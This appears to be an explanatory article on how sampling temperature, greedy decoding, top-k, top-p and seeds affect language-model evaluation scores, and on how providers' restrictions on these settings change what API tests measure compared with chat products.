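# Temperature and deterministic decoding in API evaluations of language models: what they measure and how far it carries over to users

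## How a language model's answer is chosen, and what temperature changes

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write a reply by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. Researchers, companies and government institutes test them with evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The evaluator usually sends the questions from a script, through an application programming interface (API), and often sets temperature to zero so that the same question gets the same answer on every run. Most people use a model in a chat app or on a website, where the company chooses the settings, allows some randomness in the wording, and adds its own instructions and tools. An API test at temperature zero therefore measures a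 somewhat different system from the one people use, and the size of the difference depends partly on what temperature does.

### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run. At each step the model takes in everything written so far (any instructions, the question, and the part of the reply that already exists) and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities, and temperature enters here:

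p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In the formula, z_i is the score of token i, p_i is the probability that token i comes next, and T is the temperature. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The sum Σ_j runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Another piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats on the longer text.

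Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the randomness comes from this pick, and that the model's scores are the same every time given the same text and the same arithmetic. This also applies to "reasoning" models. They write out their working as tokens before answering, so sampling affects both the working and the final answer.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, and at T = 1 "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.40. We can calculate the probabilities at another temperature from these two, without knowing the scores. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that changing T is equivalent to raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing both by their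 sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 for "yes" and 0.31 for "no".

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Odds of "yes" to "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.6 to 1 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | no limit |

"Yes" stays more likely than "no" at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, only how much the ranking affects the choice. If "no" is the right answer, the model answers correctly 40% of the time at T = 1, 12% of the time at T = 0.2 and never at T = 0, even though what it has learned is the same.

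Temperature changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens proportionally more than those of likely ones. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-service program choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top action, looking up the order, has probability 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2. The bottom one, denying the customer's request, has probability 0.001 at T = 0.5, 0.019 at T = 1 and 0.079 at T = 2. Doubling the temperature from 1 makes the denial about four times as likely. Halving it makes the denial very rare, but only a temperature of zero rules it out.

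The term "temperature" comes from physics, where a hotter system spreads over more of its possible states. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, traces temperature sampling to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

### What temperature zero does

Putting T = 0 into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the setting skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding. It matches the formula's limit as T approaches zero, except when two tokens tie exactly for the highest score. In that case, as Hydari and Iqbal note, the limit is an even split between them, while greedy code follows a fixed rule, typically taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. In theory, greedy decoding gives one answer per question, but API answers still vary at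 temperature zero in practice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

That one answer is not necessarily the model's best guess, or even its most likely answer.

Suppose the first token of an answer is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A there are two equally likely continuations, so each complete answer beginning with A has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding misses this answer, the most likely one, because it picks A at the first step and does not go back.

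Lowering the temperature part of the way shifts probability in the same direction. At T = 0.5, A rises to 0.69 and each of its two answers to about 0.35, while the answer that was likeliest at T = 1 falls from 0.36 to about 0.30 (assuming the leftover 0.1 after B belongs to a single other continuation). If temperature acted on whole answers, it would have raised that answer to 0.42, but it acts on the probabilities of each next token. The yes-or-no table is exact only because each answer in it is one token long.

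Searching directly for the most likely whole answer is impractical because there are too many candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Even if the search succeeded, the result could be poor. Welleck and colleagues cite work on translation models in which an exact search for the most likely output often returned an empty one. They also borrow an analogy with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that is not a typical result. Greedy decoding has a related weakness in long texts, where it can get stuck repeating itself.

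An evaluator who uses greedy decoding gets the answer that a particular rule selects. In the A-and-B example, a user whose chat product samples at T = 1 would see that answer 30% of the time.

### Top-k, top-p and the seed

Sampling from the whole vocabulary risks drawing implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over a reply of 500 tokens, the decoder would then almost certainly draw at least one, and the rest of the reply would build on it. Two common settings reduce this risk by removing the least likely tokens before each draw.

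Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that many prefer top-p because the number of tokens it keeps depends on how the probability is spread. A fixed k lets in nonsense when one or two tokens hold nearly all the probability, and it discards reasonable options when many tokens are about equally likely.

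By convention, the decoder applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. Temperature doesn't change which options top-k keeps, because it preserves their ranking, but it can change which options top-p keeps. In the customer-service example with p = 0.9, three of the four actions survive at T = 1 and two at T = 0.5. With p = 0.85 and T = 0.5, only one survives, so the output is the same as under greedy decoding even though the temperature is well above zero. Reporting the temperature without top-p therefore does not fully describe how an evaluation's answers were chosen.

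The seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random. For each token, the generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and each candidate token covers a part of that interval equal in length to its probability. With the same seed, settings and probabilities, the draws repeat and so does the text. At a different temperature, the same seed can produce different text. A draw of 0.65 selects "no" at T = 1, where "yes" covers the interval up to 0.60, but selects "yes" at T = 0.5, where "yes" covers it up to 0.69. At temperature zero there is no draw, so the seed has no effect. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test configuration affects model rankings, set a seed anyway so that runs would be repeatable if someone later raised the temperature.

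### Two ways to reach a model

A developer who uses the API writes a program that sends text and settings to the model and gets raw text back. Someone who uses a chat product types into a box, and the company's software puts together the request. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, who compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the matching APIs, broke the route from question to answer into layers. The main differences, by their account, are these:

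| Layer | In the chat product | Through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions from the company, placed before the user's message | None beyond what the developer writes, as far as outsiders can see |
| Routing | Account, subscription tier or membership of a test group may decide which variant answers | The developer names a model |
| Context and memory | Custom instructions, earlier conversation, stored memories | The messages the developer sends |
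| Decoding and reasoning settings | The company's choice, usually undisclosed | The developer's choice, where the model accepts one |
| Tools | Web search and other tools may start automatically | None unless the developer asks for them |
| Serving | The company's scheduling, batching of requests and caching | Similar machinery, possibly under other policies |
| Filters and display | Possible filtering, plus citations and formatting | Raw text |

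Wang and colleagues add that outsiders cannot check whether a model with the same name is the same version in the API and the chat product, which complicates every row of the table. Temperature is only one of those rows. Even if an evaluator learned the chat product's temperature and used it in an API call, they would be testing a model without the product's hidden instructions, memory or tools.

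### Why evaluators settled on zero

Early large benchmarks already used temperature zero, but not for every test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, ran 30 models on a common set of tests. *Cost-Effective Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Generation Inference* (2023) used HELM's settings as a baseline and lists some of them: temperature 0 for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 0.2 for the programming tests HumanEval and APPS, and 0.3 for XSum, a summarization test. Welleck and colleagues note that Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models used greedy decoding. The practice continues in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle individual characters and ran every model at temperature 0.0.

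The usual reason for deterministic decoding is repeatability. The SyntaxBench documentation gives this reason, and *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), a study of when models decline to answer, used greedy decoding on six models for "better reproducibility". Rerunning the test should produce the same score, so if the score changes after someone edits the prompt, the edit is the likely cause.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) makes a more ambitious version of the argument. It reasons that because its task has exactly one correct answer, sampling would add variance without adding information. This is fair if the aim is to learn which answer the model ranks first, but not if the aim is to learn how often a user would get the right answer. Greedy decoding gives the same result whether a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.60 or 0.99. Joshi, Aggarwal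 and colleagues (2026) make this objection most forcefully in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that a model defines a distribution of possible answers to each question and that an evaluation that keeps only one hides the rest.

Cost is the next reason to use greedy decoding. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) tested three models on 240 arithmetic questions, once each with greedy decoding and four times each at every sampled temperature, for a total of 720 greedy answers and 2,880 at each of the other settings. The saving is considerable for a long test on an expensive model, but greedy decoding measures something different. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), on methods for comparing models, describes a lower temperature as a different way of generating text, "not a cheaper way to evaluate the same one".

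Evaluators also hoped that greedy decoding would produce fewer unusable answers. A marking script looks for a letter or number in an expected place and may miss it in a rambling reply. *Glitter or Gold?* (2023), which used a model to extract data from companies' sustainability reports, chose greedy decoding partly to keep the model close to its instructions. There is little evidence that this helps. Grover told the models to output only the final number and counted how often they complied. Mixtral-8x7B complied 58.8% of the time with greedy decoding and 56.7% at T = 1. Qwen2.5-3B complied every time at every temperature, and OLMoE-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, almost never complied at any temperature.

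The marking script seems to matter far more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, took a single set of greedy answers from the model Qwen3-8B to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and marked it with three different rules for finding the answer in the text. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In another of Verma's experiments on the same test, also at temperature zero, raising the maximum length of a reply from 8 tokens to 1,024 increased accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%, mostly because the short limit cut replies off before they reached an answer. Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation in scores, but not the effects of marking rules or length limits.

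*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes two established evaluation practices, greedy decoding and averaging over several runs sampled at a temperature above zero. Evaluators can no longer always choose between them, since 33 of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* offer no control over temperature.

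## Deciding what the score is meant to measure

Greedy decoding and averaging over sampled runs measure different things, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing a temperature. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the choice is mostly between greedy accuracy, average success probability and pass@k.

### Three quantities

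In a test with N items, the success probability p_i of item i is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. It depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, so an item usually has a different p_i at T = 1 than at T = 0.5.

Greedy accuracy is the share of items on which the greedy answer is right. If g_i is 1 when greedy decoding gets item i right and 0 when it doesn't, then

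greedy accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i g_i

The average success probability is

average success probability = (1/N) Σ_i p_i

A user who asks each question once can expect this score if they use the same model under the same conditions. To estimate p_i, the evaluator samples n answers to the item and divides the number of correct answers, c, by n.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, averaged over the items. All k answers to item i are wrong with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

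pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

At k = 1 this is the same as the average success probability, which papers therefore often report as pass@1.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Its authors wrote the HumanEval test for this purpose, with 164 programming problems that each have several unit tests, which are small checks that a correct program passes. On three of the problems, a single answer from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of success. Across the three, the average chance is 36%, pass@10 is 63% and pass@100 is 80%. Most of the increase comes from the two problems that the model usually fails.

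To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues sampled n = 200 answers to each problem and computed, for values of k up to 100,

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Putting c/n into the earlier formula instead gives results that are too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and we sample two answers to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. With c/n, the earlier formula gives 0 when neither answer is correct, which happens a quarter of the time. It gives 0.75 when one is correct, which happens half the time, and 1 when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is 0.625. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives 1 whenever at least one answer is correct, so it averages the true value of 0.75.

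Pass@k describes what a user gets only if something can pick out the correct answer. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with a single answer, and 77.5% with at least one of 100 answers. Chen and colleagues solved 44.5% when they chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token from the 100, without running the tests. The best temperature also depended on k. For a smaller Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of answers is more likely to include a correct one.

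### A test with 400 items

Suppose a test has 400 items with two options each, and the model answers with a single token. With only two options, greedy decoding is right exactly when p is above 0.5. Here are three imaginary models, sampled at T = 1:

| Model | Success probability | Greedy accuracy | Average success probability | pass@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 on 200 items, 0.6 on 100, 0.4 on 100 | 75% | 70% | 97.8% |
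| B | 0.7 on every item | 100% | 70% | 99.8% |
| C | 0.45 on every item | 0% | 45% | 95.0% |

Users who ask once do equally well with models A and B, which each give the right answer 70% of the time (a single sampled run would typically score within about two points of that). Greedy decoding gives B a 25-point lead because it rounds every 0.7 probability of a correct answer up to 1. Model C is right almost half the time when sampled, but it scores zero under greedy decoding because the wrong option is slightly more likely on every item.

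A greedy score therefore gives only a rough idea of the average success probability. On a two-option test, a model with 75% greedy accuracy could have an average anywhere from just above 37.5% to just below 87.5%. The average is near the low end if the model gives the correct answer a probability just above 50% on the items it gets right and 0% on the rest. It is near the high end if those probabilities are 100% and just below 50%.

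The pass@5 column is useless here because tossing a coin would give at least one right answer in five tries on 96.9% of items, which is higher than model C's score. Pass@k is informative when a lucky guess is unlikely, such as when the answer is a working program.

### When the answer is longer than one token

In real evaluations, unlike in this example, many different chains of reasoning can end in the same final answer. Suppose a model can start on a problem in three ways. One has probability 0.4 and leads to the answer 15. The other two have probability 0.3 each and both lead to 12. Greedy decoding takes the first way and returns 15, although 60% of sampled answers would be 12. The probability of success on an item is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in the right answer, but greedy decoding follows only one path.

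Text produced by choosing the most likely word at every step can be very unrepresentative of what the model produces when sampling. Aboulalaâ gives an example in which the most likely word has probability 0.45. If that were true at each of ten steps, only about one sampled text in 2,900 would have the most likely word at all ten.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. A boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes and won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class he attends. He has to attend six, so he can miss 4. Qwen2-7B answered 4 with greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. The paper presents this as a question that greedy decoding solves, but the greedy answer rests on faulty working. The model divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted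 that 6 from 10. The question adds a full mark to the model's greedy accuracy and about 0.11 of a mark to its average success probability, and the second figure seems a much better description of what the model can do.

An evaluator who wants the most common final answer can sample several answers and take a majority vote. The score then measures the accuracy of the vote, not the accuracy of the single answer a user gets by asking once. On the 400-item test, a vote over ten answers (splitting ties at random) would raise model B's score from 70% to about 90%, and with more answers it would approach the 100% that model B scores with greedy decoding.

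### How far apart the scores are in practice

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 and no top-p cut-off, taking 16 to 128 samples per item. The table averages their results over six open models and GPT-4-Turbo.

| Test | What the model writes | Greedy minus sampled score, average (points) | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 15.8 | 5.5 to 26.7 |
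| Arena-Hard | Replies to technical requests | 3.9 | −0.1 to 7.6 |
| GSM8K | Working and a number | 3.8 | 0.7 to 11.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | Reasoning and a multiple-choice answer | 0.9 | −2.9 to 2.7 |
| MixEval | Short factual answers | 0.7 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Replies to general requests | −0.4 | −2.4 to 2.4 |

The gap is largest for programs, probably because one bad token can break a program and sampling from the whole vocabulary gives many chances to choose one. Song and colleagues attribute the small gaps on MMLU-Redux and MixEval to the limited range of possible answers. AlpacaEval 2 was the exception in their results, since six of the seven models did slightly better there when sampled. They suggest that its requests are easier and are more often for information than for code.

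Some rankings also changed. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B beat Yi-1.5-6B 83.5% to 74.5% with greedy decoding but lost 72.0% to 73.1% with sampling. This is close to the hypothetical case of models A and B, because one model leads by 9 points on the test but users would notice almost no difference between them.

By contrast, reasoning models that write long chains of working generally do better with sampling than with greedy decoding, according to *Light-R1* (2025), a report on training such models. Greedy decoding has more opportunity to get stuck repeating itself when the working is longer. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open reasoning model, recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition, according to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Developers of these models have therefore moved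 towards measuring the average success probability. *QuestA* (2025), for instance, estimates pass@1 from about 32 answers per question, sampled at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95.

Sometimes the choice makes hardly any difference. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. On MMLU-Redux, Llama-3.3-70B was right 80.5% of the time at all three. Even at T = 1 it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten on 94% of the questions. Almost every p_i for this model must therefore be close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for greedy accuracy to differ from the average success probability. The much smaller Llama-3-8B was this consistent on 53% of questions at T = 0.3 and 11% at T = 1, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 43%. Pinhanez and colleagues didn't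 run greedy decoding, but their results suggest that a model like B, equally unsure about every question, is an extreme case and that the problem is worst for small models.

Greedy decoding may also be fairly safe for comparisons within one model. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much five mid-sized models gain from chain-of-thought (writing out reasoning before answering) on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Switching from greedy decoding to T = 0.7 changed the average gain by −0.2 points against one baseline (95% interval −1.4 to 1.0) and by −0.7 points against another (−1.8 to 0.4). A gain is a difference between two scores, so any effect of sampling that is equal in both conditions cancels out. The result gives some support for testing prompts with greedy decoding, but it doesn't show that a model's greedy score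 is close to what its users get.

No fixed correction converts a greedy score into an average success probability, because whether the greedy score is higher or lower than that probability depends on the model and the task.

### Arguments for greedy scores

One argument for greedy decoding is that a question with one right answer calls for the model's best answer. This has some theoretical support, since, as Aboulalaâ explains, choosing the single most probable output is the best rule if every wrong output is equally bad. That assumption is reasonable for a multiple-choice question but makes little sense for an essay, where a text that differs from the ideal one by a comma would count as a complete failure.

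Greedy decoding also often gives better answers to short questions. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that accepts images and text, scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with greedy decoding, compared with 71.2% and 71.8% with two sampling methods at T = 1. This is a good reason for a company to use greedy decoding in such a product, but if the product samples, reporting its greedy score would overstate its accuracy, in this case by 1.4 to 2 points.

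A second argument for temperature zero is fairness, since using the same setting for every model ensures that the evaluator measures the same quantity for each. But that quantity may not be the one the reader cares about. A and B had identical settings in the 400-item example, as did Qwen2-7B and Yi-1.5-6B on GSM8K, and both comparisons would have misled someone choosing a model for a chat service.

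Greedy decoding is easier to justify for debugging, because when a program that calls a model fails, its developer wants to reproduce the failure exactly. Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic decoding as a norm, but even they call it indispensable for debugging and for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken.

A regression test scored by greedy accuracy can still mislead, because it is good at detecting that an output has changed but poor at measuring how much worse the model has become. If a change lowers model B's success probability from 0.7 to 0.55 on every item, the accuracy users see drops by 15 points, but greedy accuracy stays at 100%. If a later change lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, users notice almost nothing, but greedy accuracy falls to zero.

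Some products run at temperature zero, such as a program that extracts figures from thousands of invoices. For these, greedy accuracy is the right thing to measure, provided the test uses the product's own prompts and documents.

### Arguments against greedy scores

People who use a chat product receive sampled answers, so the average success probability reflects their experience better than a greedy score does if it is measured at the product's temperature. Companies usually don't disclose that temperature. If a product ran model B at T = 0.5, its users would get correct answers 84% of the time. An evaluator who sampled at T = 1 would report 70%, and one who used greedy decoding would report 100%, so both would be off by about 15 percentage points. Hidden instructions and tools can shift the product's score further.

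A greedy score doesn't show how much a model's answers vary, and neither does an average over repeated samples. At T = 1 on MMLU-Redux, Pinhanez and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for deepseek-llm-7b (46.5%) and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B base model (46.2%), but deepseek answered consistently on 34% of the questions and Granite on only 11%. A customer-service company would care about that difference, since it doesn't want to tell two customers different things. Evaluators can fix this by publishing how many answers were right on each item, along with the average. Finding rare harmful answers takes many more samples, and an average is of little use for that.

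Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that greedy decoding underestimates how well models handle reworded questions. They tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding, and on three kinds of rewording. For each model, they divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means the rewording did not lower accuracy. Claude's ratios were between 0.85 and 0.91 with sampling and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding.

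However, the sampled score in this experiment is a majority vote over ten answers at T = 0.7, and it is compared with the score of a single answer, so the advantage may come from the voting. The majority vote also doesn't measure how a user who asks once would fare. Averaging the individual scores of the same ten answers would have measured that without more model calls.

### Opinions and simulated populations

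Some evaluations have no right answer. Researchers ask models what people would think or buy, and treat repeated answers as a simulated population. Greedy decoding can remove the variation they want to measure, since a thousand greedy answers to the same prompt should be identical.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues show in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) that a higher temperature doesn't necessarily solve this. In a pilot, they asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to choose one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At T = 0.2, every answer was Chicago O'Hare. At T = 1, 97% were O'Hare and 3% were Midway, Chicago's second airport. The answers barely varied even at T = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because those probabilities heavily favoured O'Hare.

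For their main experiments they asked a different question. They gave the model a list of 300 airports and told it to write out the probability of travelling to each, all in one answer. In the pilot, these written lists named 35 destinations at T = 0.2 and 34 at T = 1. Temperature zero did little damage to them: over 20 answers, the number of destinations fell from 32 at T = 0.2 to 27. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B it was 100 at both settings. The variety is in the text of each answer, so it survives when the decoder stops drawing at random. (Repeated answers at zero still differed a little, which Huang and colleagues put down to the arithmetic of the graphics chips.)

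The two ways of asking gave very different results for the same model. At T = 1, the single choices and the written lists were 0.61 apart on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Neither has been shown to be realistic, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare them with the choices of real travellers. The researchers also had to rescale the written probabilities, because only 40% of the lists across nine models added up to within 5% of 1.

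Changing the model mattered more than switching to greedy decoding. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the 20 traveller profiles. Someone forecasting demand from the probabilities a model writes can therefore use temperature zero with little loss, but should check the forecast against a second model. To simulate travellers one at a time, a researcher needs to measure single choices at the temperature the simulation will use, and may find that nearly all the simulated travellers choose Chicago.

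## Setting the temperature: what models accept and how scores respond

To measure greedy accuracy, an evaluator needs a model that accepts temperature zero, and by late 2026 many leading models don't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all withdrawn or restricted the temperature setting. Some of their models return an error if temperature is set to zero. Others ignore the setting and reply as usual, which is worse because the evaluator may never find out.

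### What the providers allow

Companies publish migration guides that tell developers what to change in their programs when they switch to a newer model. The rules in this table come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and its earlier guide to Claude Opus 5, and guides from Google and Google Cloud.

| Model | What happens to a temperature setting | Can an evaluator get temperature zero? |
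| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Any non-default value returns an error | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic says to leave it out; some values return an error | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI says to remove it | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI says to remove it unless reasoning effort is "none" | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The API ignores it | No |
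| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Google says to remove it | No documented way |

On the GPT-6 models, an evaluator can set the temperature to zero only with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning off to make a mathematics test repeatable will probably change the score far more than sampling would have. OpenAI's guide covers models only up to GPT-6.1, so the quickest way to find out whether this restriction applies to GPT-6.2 Astra is to send it a request that sets a temperature.

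The same guide tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities when reasoning is on. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. On a yes-or-no question with a one-token answer, a single request could show that "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.40, and the evaluator could then calculate the probabilities at any other temperature. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator has to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. Estimating the 0.60 to within about five percentage points takes nearly 400 answers.

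The rules for the GPT-5 models are harder to establish. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 lists reasoning efforts from "none" to "max" but doesn't mention temperature. According to *openai chat completions*, a set of notes from outside OpenAI, the company's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 fix temperature and top-p at 1 and return an error if a request sets either one or a seed. A bug report by siva01, a user of the website software Drupal, partly confirms this by quoting the error that appeared when Drupal's AI assistant sent a top-p value to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models. The notes add that GPT-5.2 may accept a temperature at effort "none", which would match the GPT-6 rule.

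Anthropic restricted sampling settings in steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, accepted either temperature or top-p but not both in one request. Opus 4.7 then rejected all non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* extends the restriction to Claude Fable 5. An old test script can look correct until it runs, because most of Anthropic's programming libraries still define the three settings for earlier models. The Python library dropped them in version 1.0, so the library itself raises an error.

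Google deprecated the three settings on 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and said that later generations would return an error for them. The first Gemini 4 model followed in October. Google Cloud's guide says that two outdated reasoning settings return an error, but it doesn't say what happens to a request that still includes a temperature. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* also tells developers to remove temperature.

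An error for one setting doesn't show that the model uses the settings it accepts. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* explains that the model returns an error for a custom frequency penalty (a setting that discourages repeated words) but not for a custom temperature. Google's advice is inconsistent. Google Cloud's migration guide says the model manages its own sampling, but its list of tips ends by suggesting that developers experiment with the sampling settings.

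Google recommends that developers who want repeatable answers use a system instruction with explicit rules for the task. This can make answers more alike by raising the probability of one of them, but the model still samples. If an instruction raised the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.95, about one answer in twenty would still be "no". The instruction also changes the prompt, so the score would apply only to products that use a similar instruction.

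### Reasoning effort as the remaining setting

Reasoning effort is the main control evaluators have left on models without a temperature setting, and its default varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon default to medium, Neon and Hydrogen to high, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to minimal. A script that doesn't specify the effort will test some models at a higher effort than others. Anthropic warns that if a developer switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without specifying it, the request succeeds and the change shows up only in cost, speed and results.

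Setting every model to "medium" doesn't make them equal either. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level allows between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it advises developers to retest the levels on their own evaluations. When a request doesn't mention reasoning, Opus 4.8 answers directly, while Opus 5 reasons first.

Reasoning tokens count towards the length limit even when the API doesn't return them. If the limit is small, Fable 5.2 can reach it while still reasoning and stop before it writes any answer. A marking script would then mark the reply wrong, as in Verma's test of very short limits. Evaluators who carry over a limit from an older model should check how many replies reached it.

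### When a model ignores the setting

Suppose a researcher sends 400 questions to Gemini 3.6 Flash, once each, with the temperature set to zero. The API accepts every request but ignores the setting, and the model samples its answers at Google's defaults (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64). The researcher then reports the score as the result of deterministic decoding, when it is a single noisy estimate of the average success probability. For a model like B in the 400-item example, the researcher would report a greedy accuracy of about 70% when the true figure is 100%.

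The setting can also stop working partway through a project. Users in a Google forum thread, *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash still accepted a temperature through the API, although Google's documentation discouraged it. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. A script that requested the older model at temperature zero would have kept running, but the new model would have ignored the setting. Someone comparing September's scores with November's could easily have attributed the difference to an edited prompt.

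More of these switches are coming. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* includes a 1 December notice from Google announcing automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon, released less than two months earlier, and for the Gemini 2.5 models, which predate the July change. Evaluators can guard against this by saving any model name the API returns with each reply and rerunning a few old questions before each new batch.

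Services that pass requests on to several companies' models can hide the problem as well. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that requests containing these settings will still go through but the settings will be ignored. An evaluator who tests ten models through such a service may see ten successful runs at "temperature zero" when some models used greedy decoding and others sampled their answers.

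Dai and Fan's counting study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, flags the 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, so readers can tell which results in the table are sampled and which are greedy.

### A test for ignored settings

An evaluator can check whether the temperature setting has an effect by sending the same open-ended prompt many times at two settings and comparing how much the answers vary. A request for one word, such as "Name an animal. Reply with one word," is convenient. The evaluator can send it 30 times at temperature zero and 30 times at the default, each time in a new conversation. Any feature of the test software that reuses saved replies should be off, since a saved reply repeats exactly at any temperature.

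A simple measure of variety is the chance that two answers from the same batch match. If answer i has probability p_i, this chance is Σ_i p_i². Suppose a model chooses among five animals:

| Temperature | Probabilities of the five animals | Chance that two answers match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.23 |
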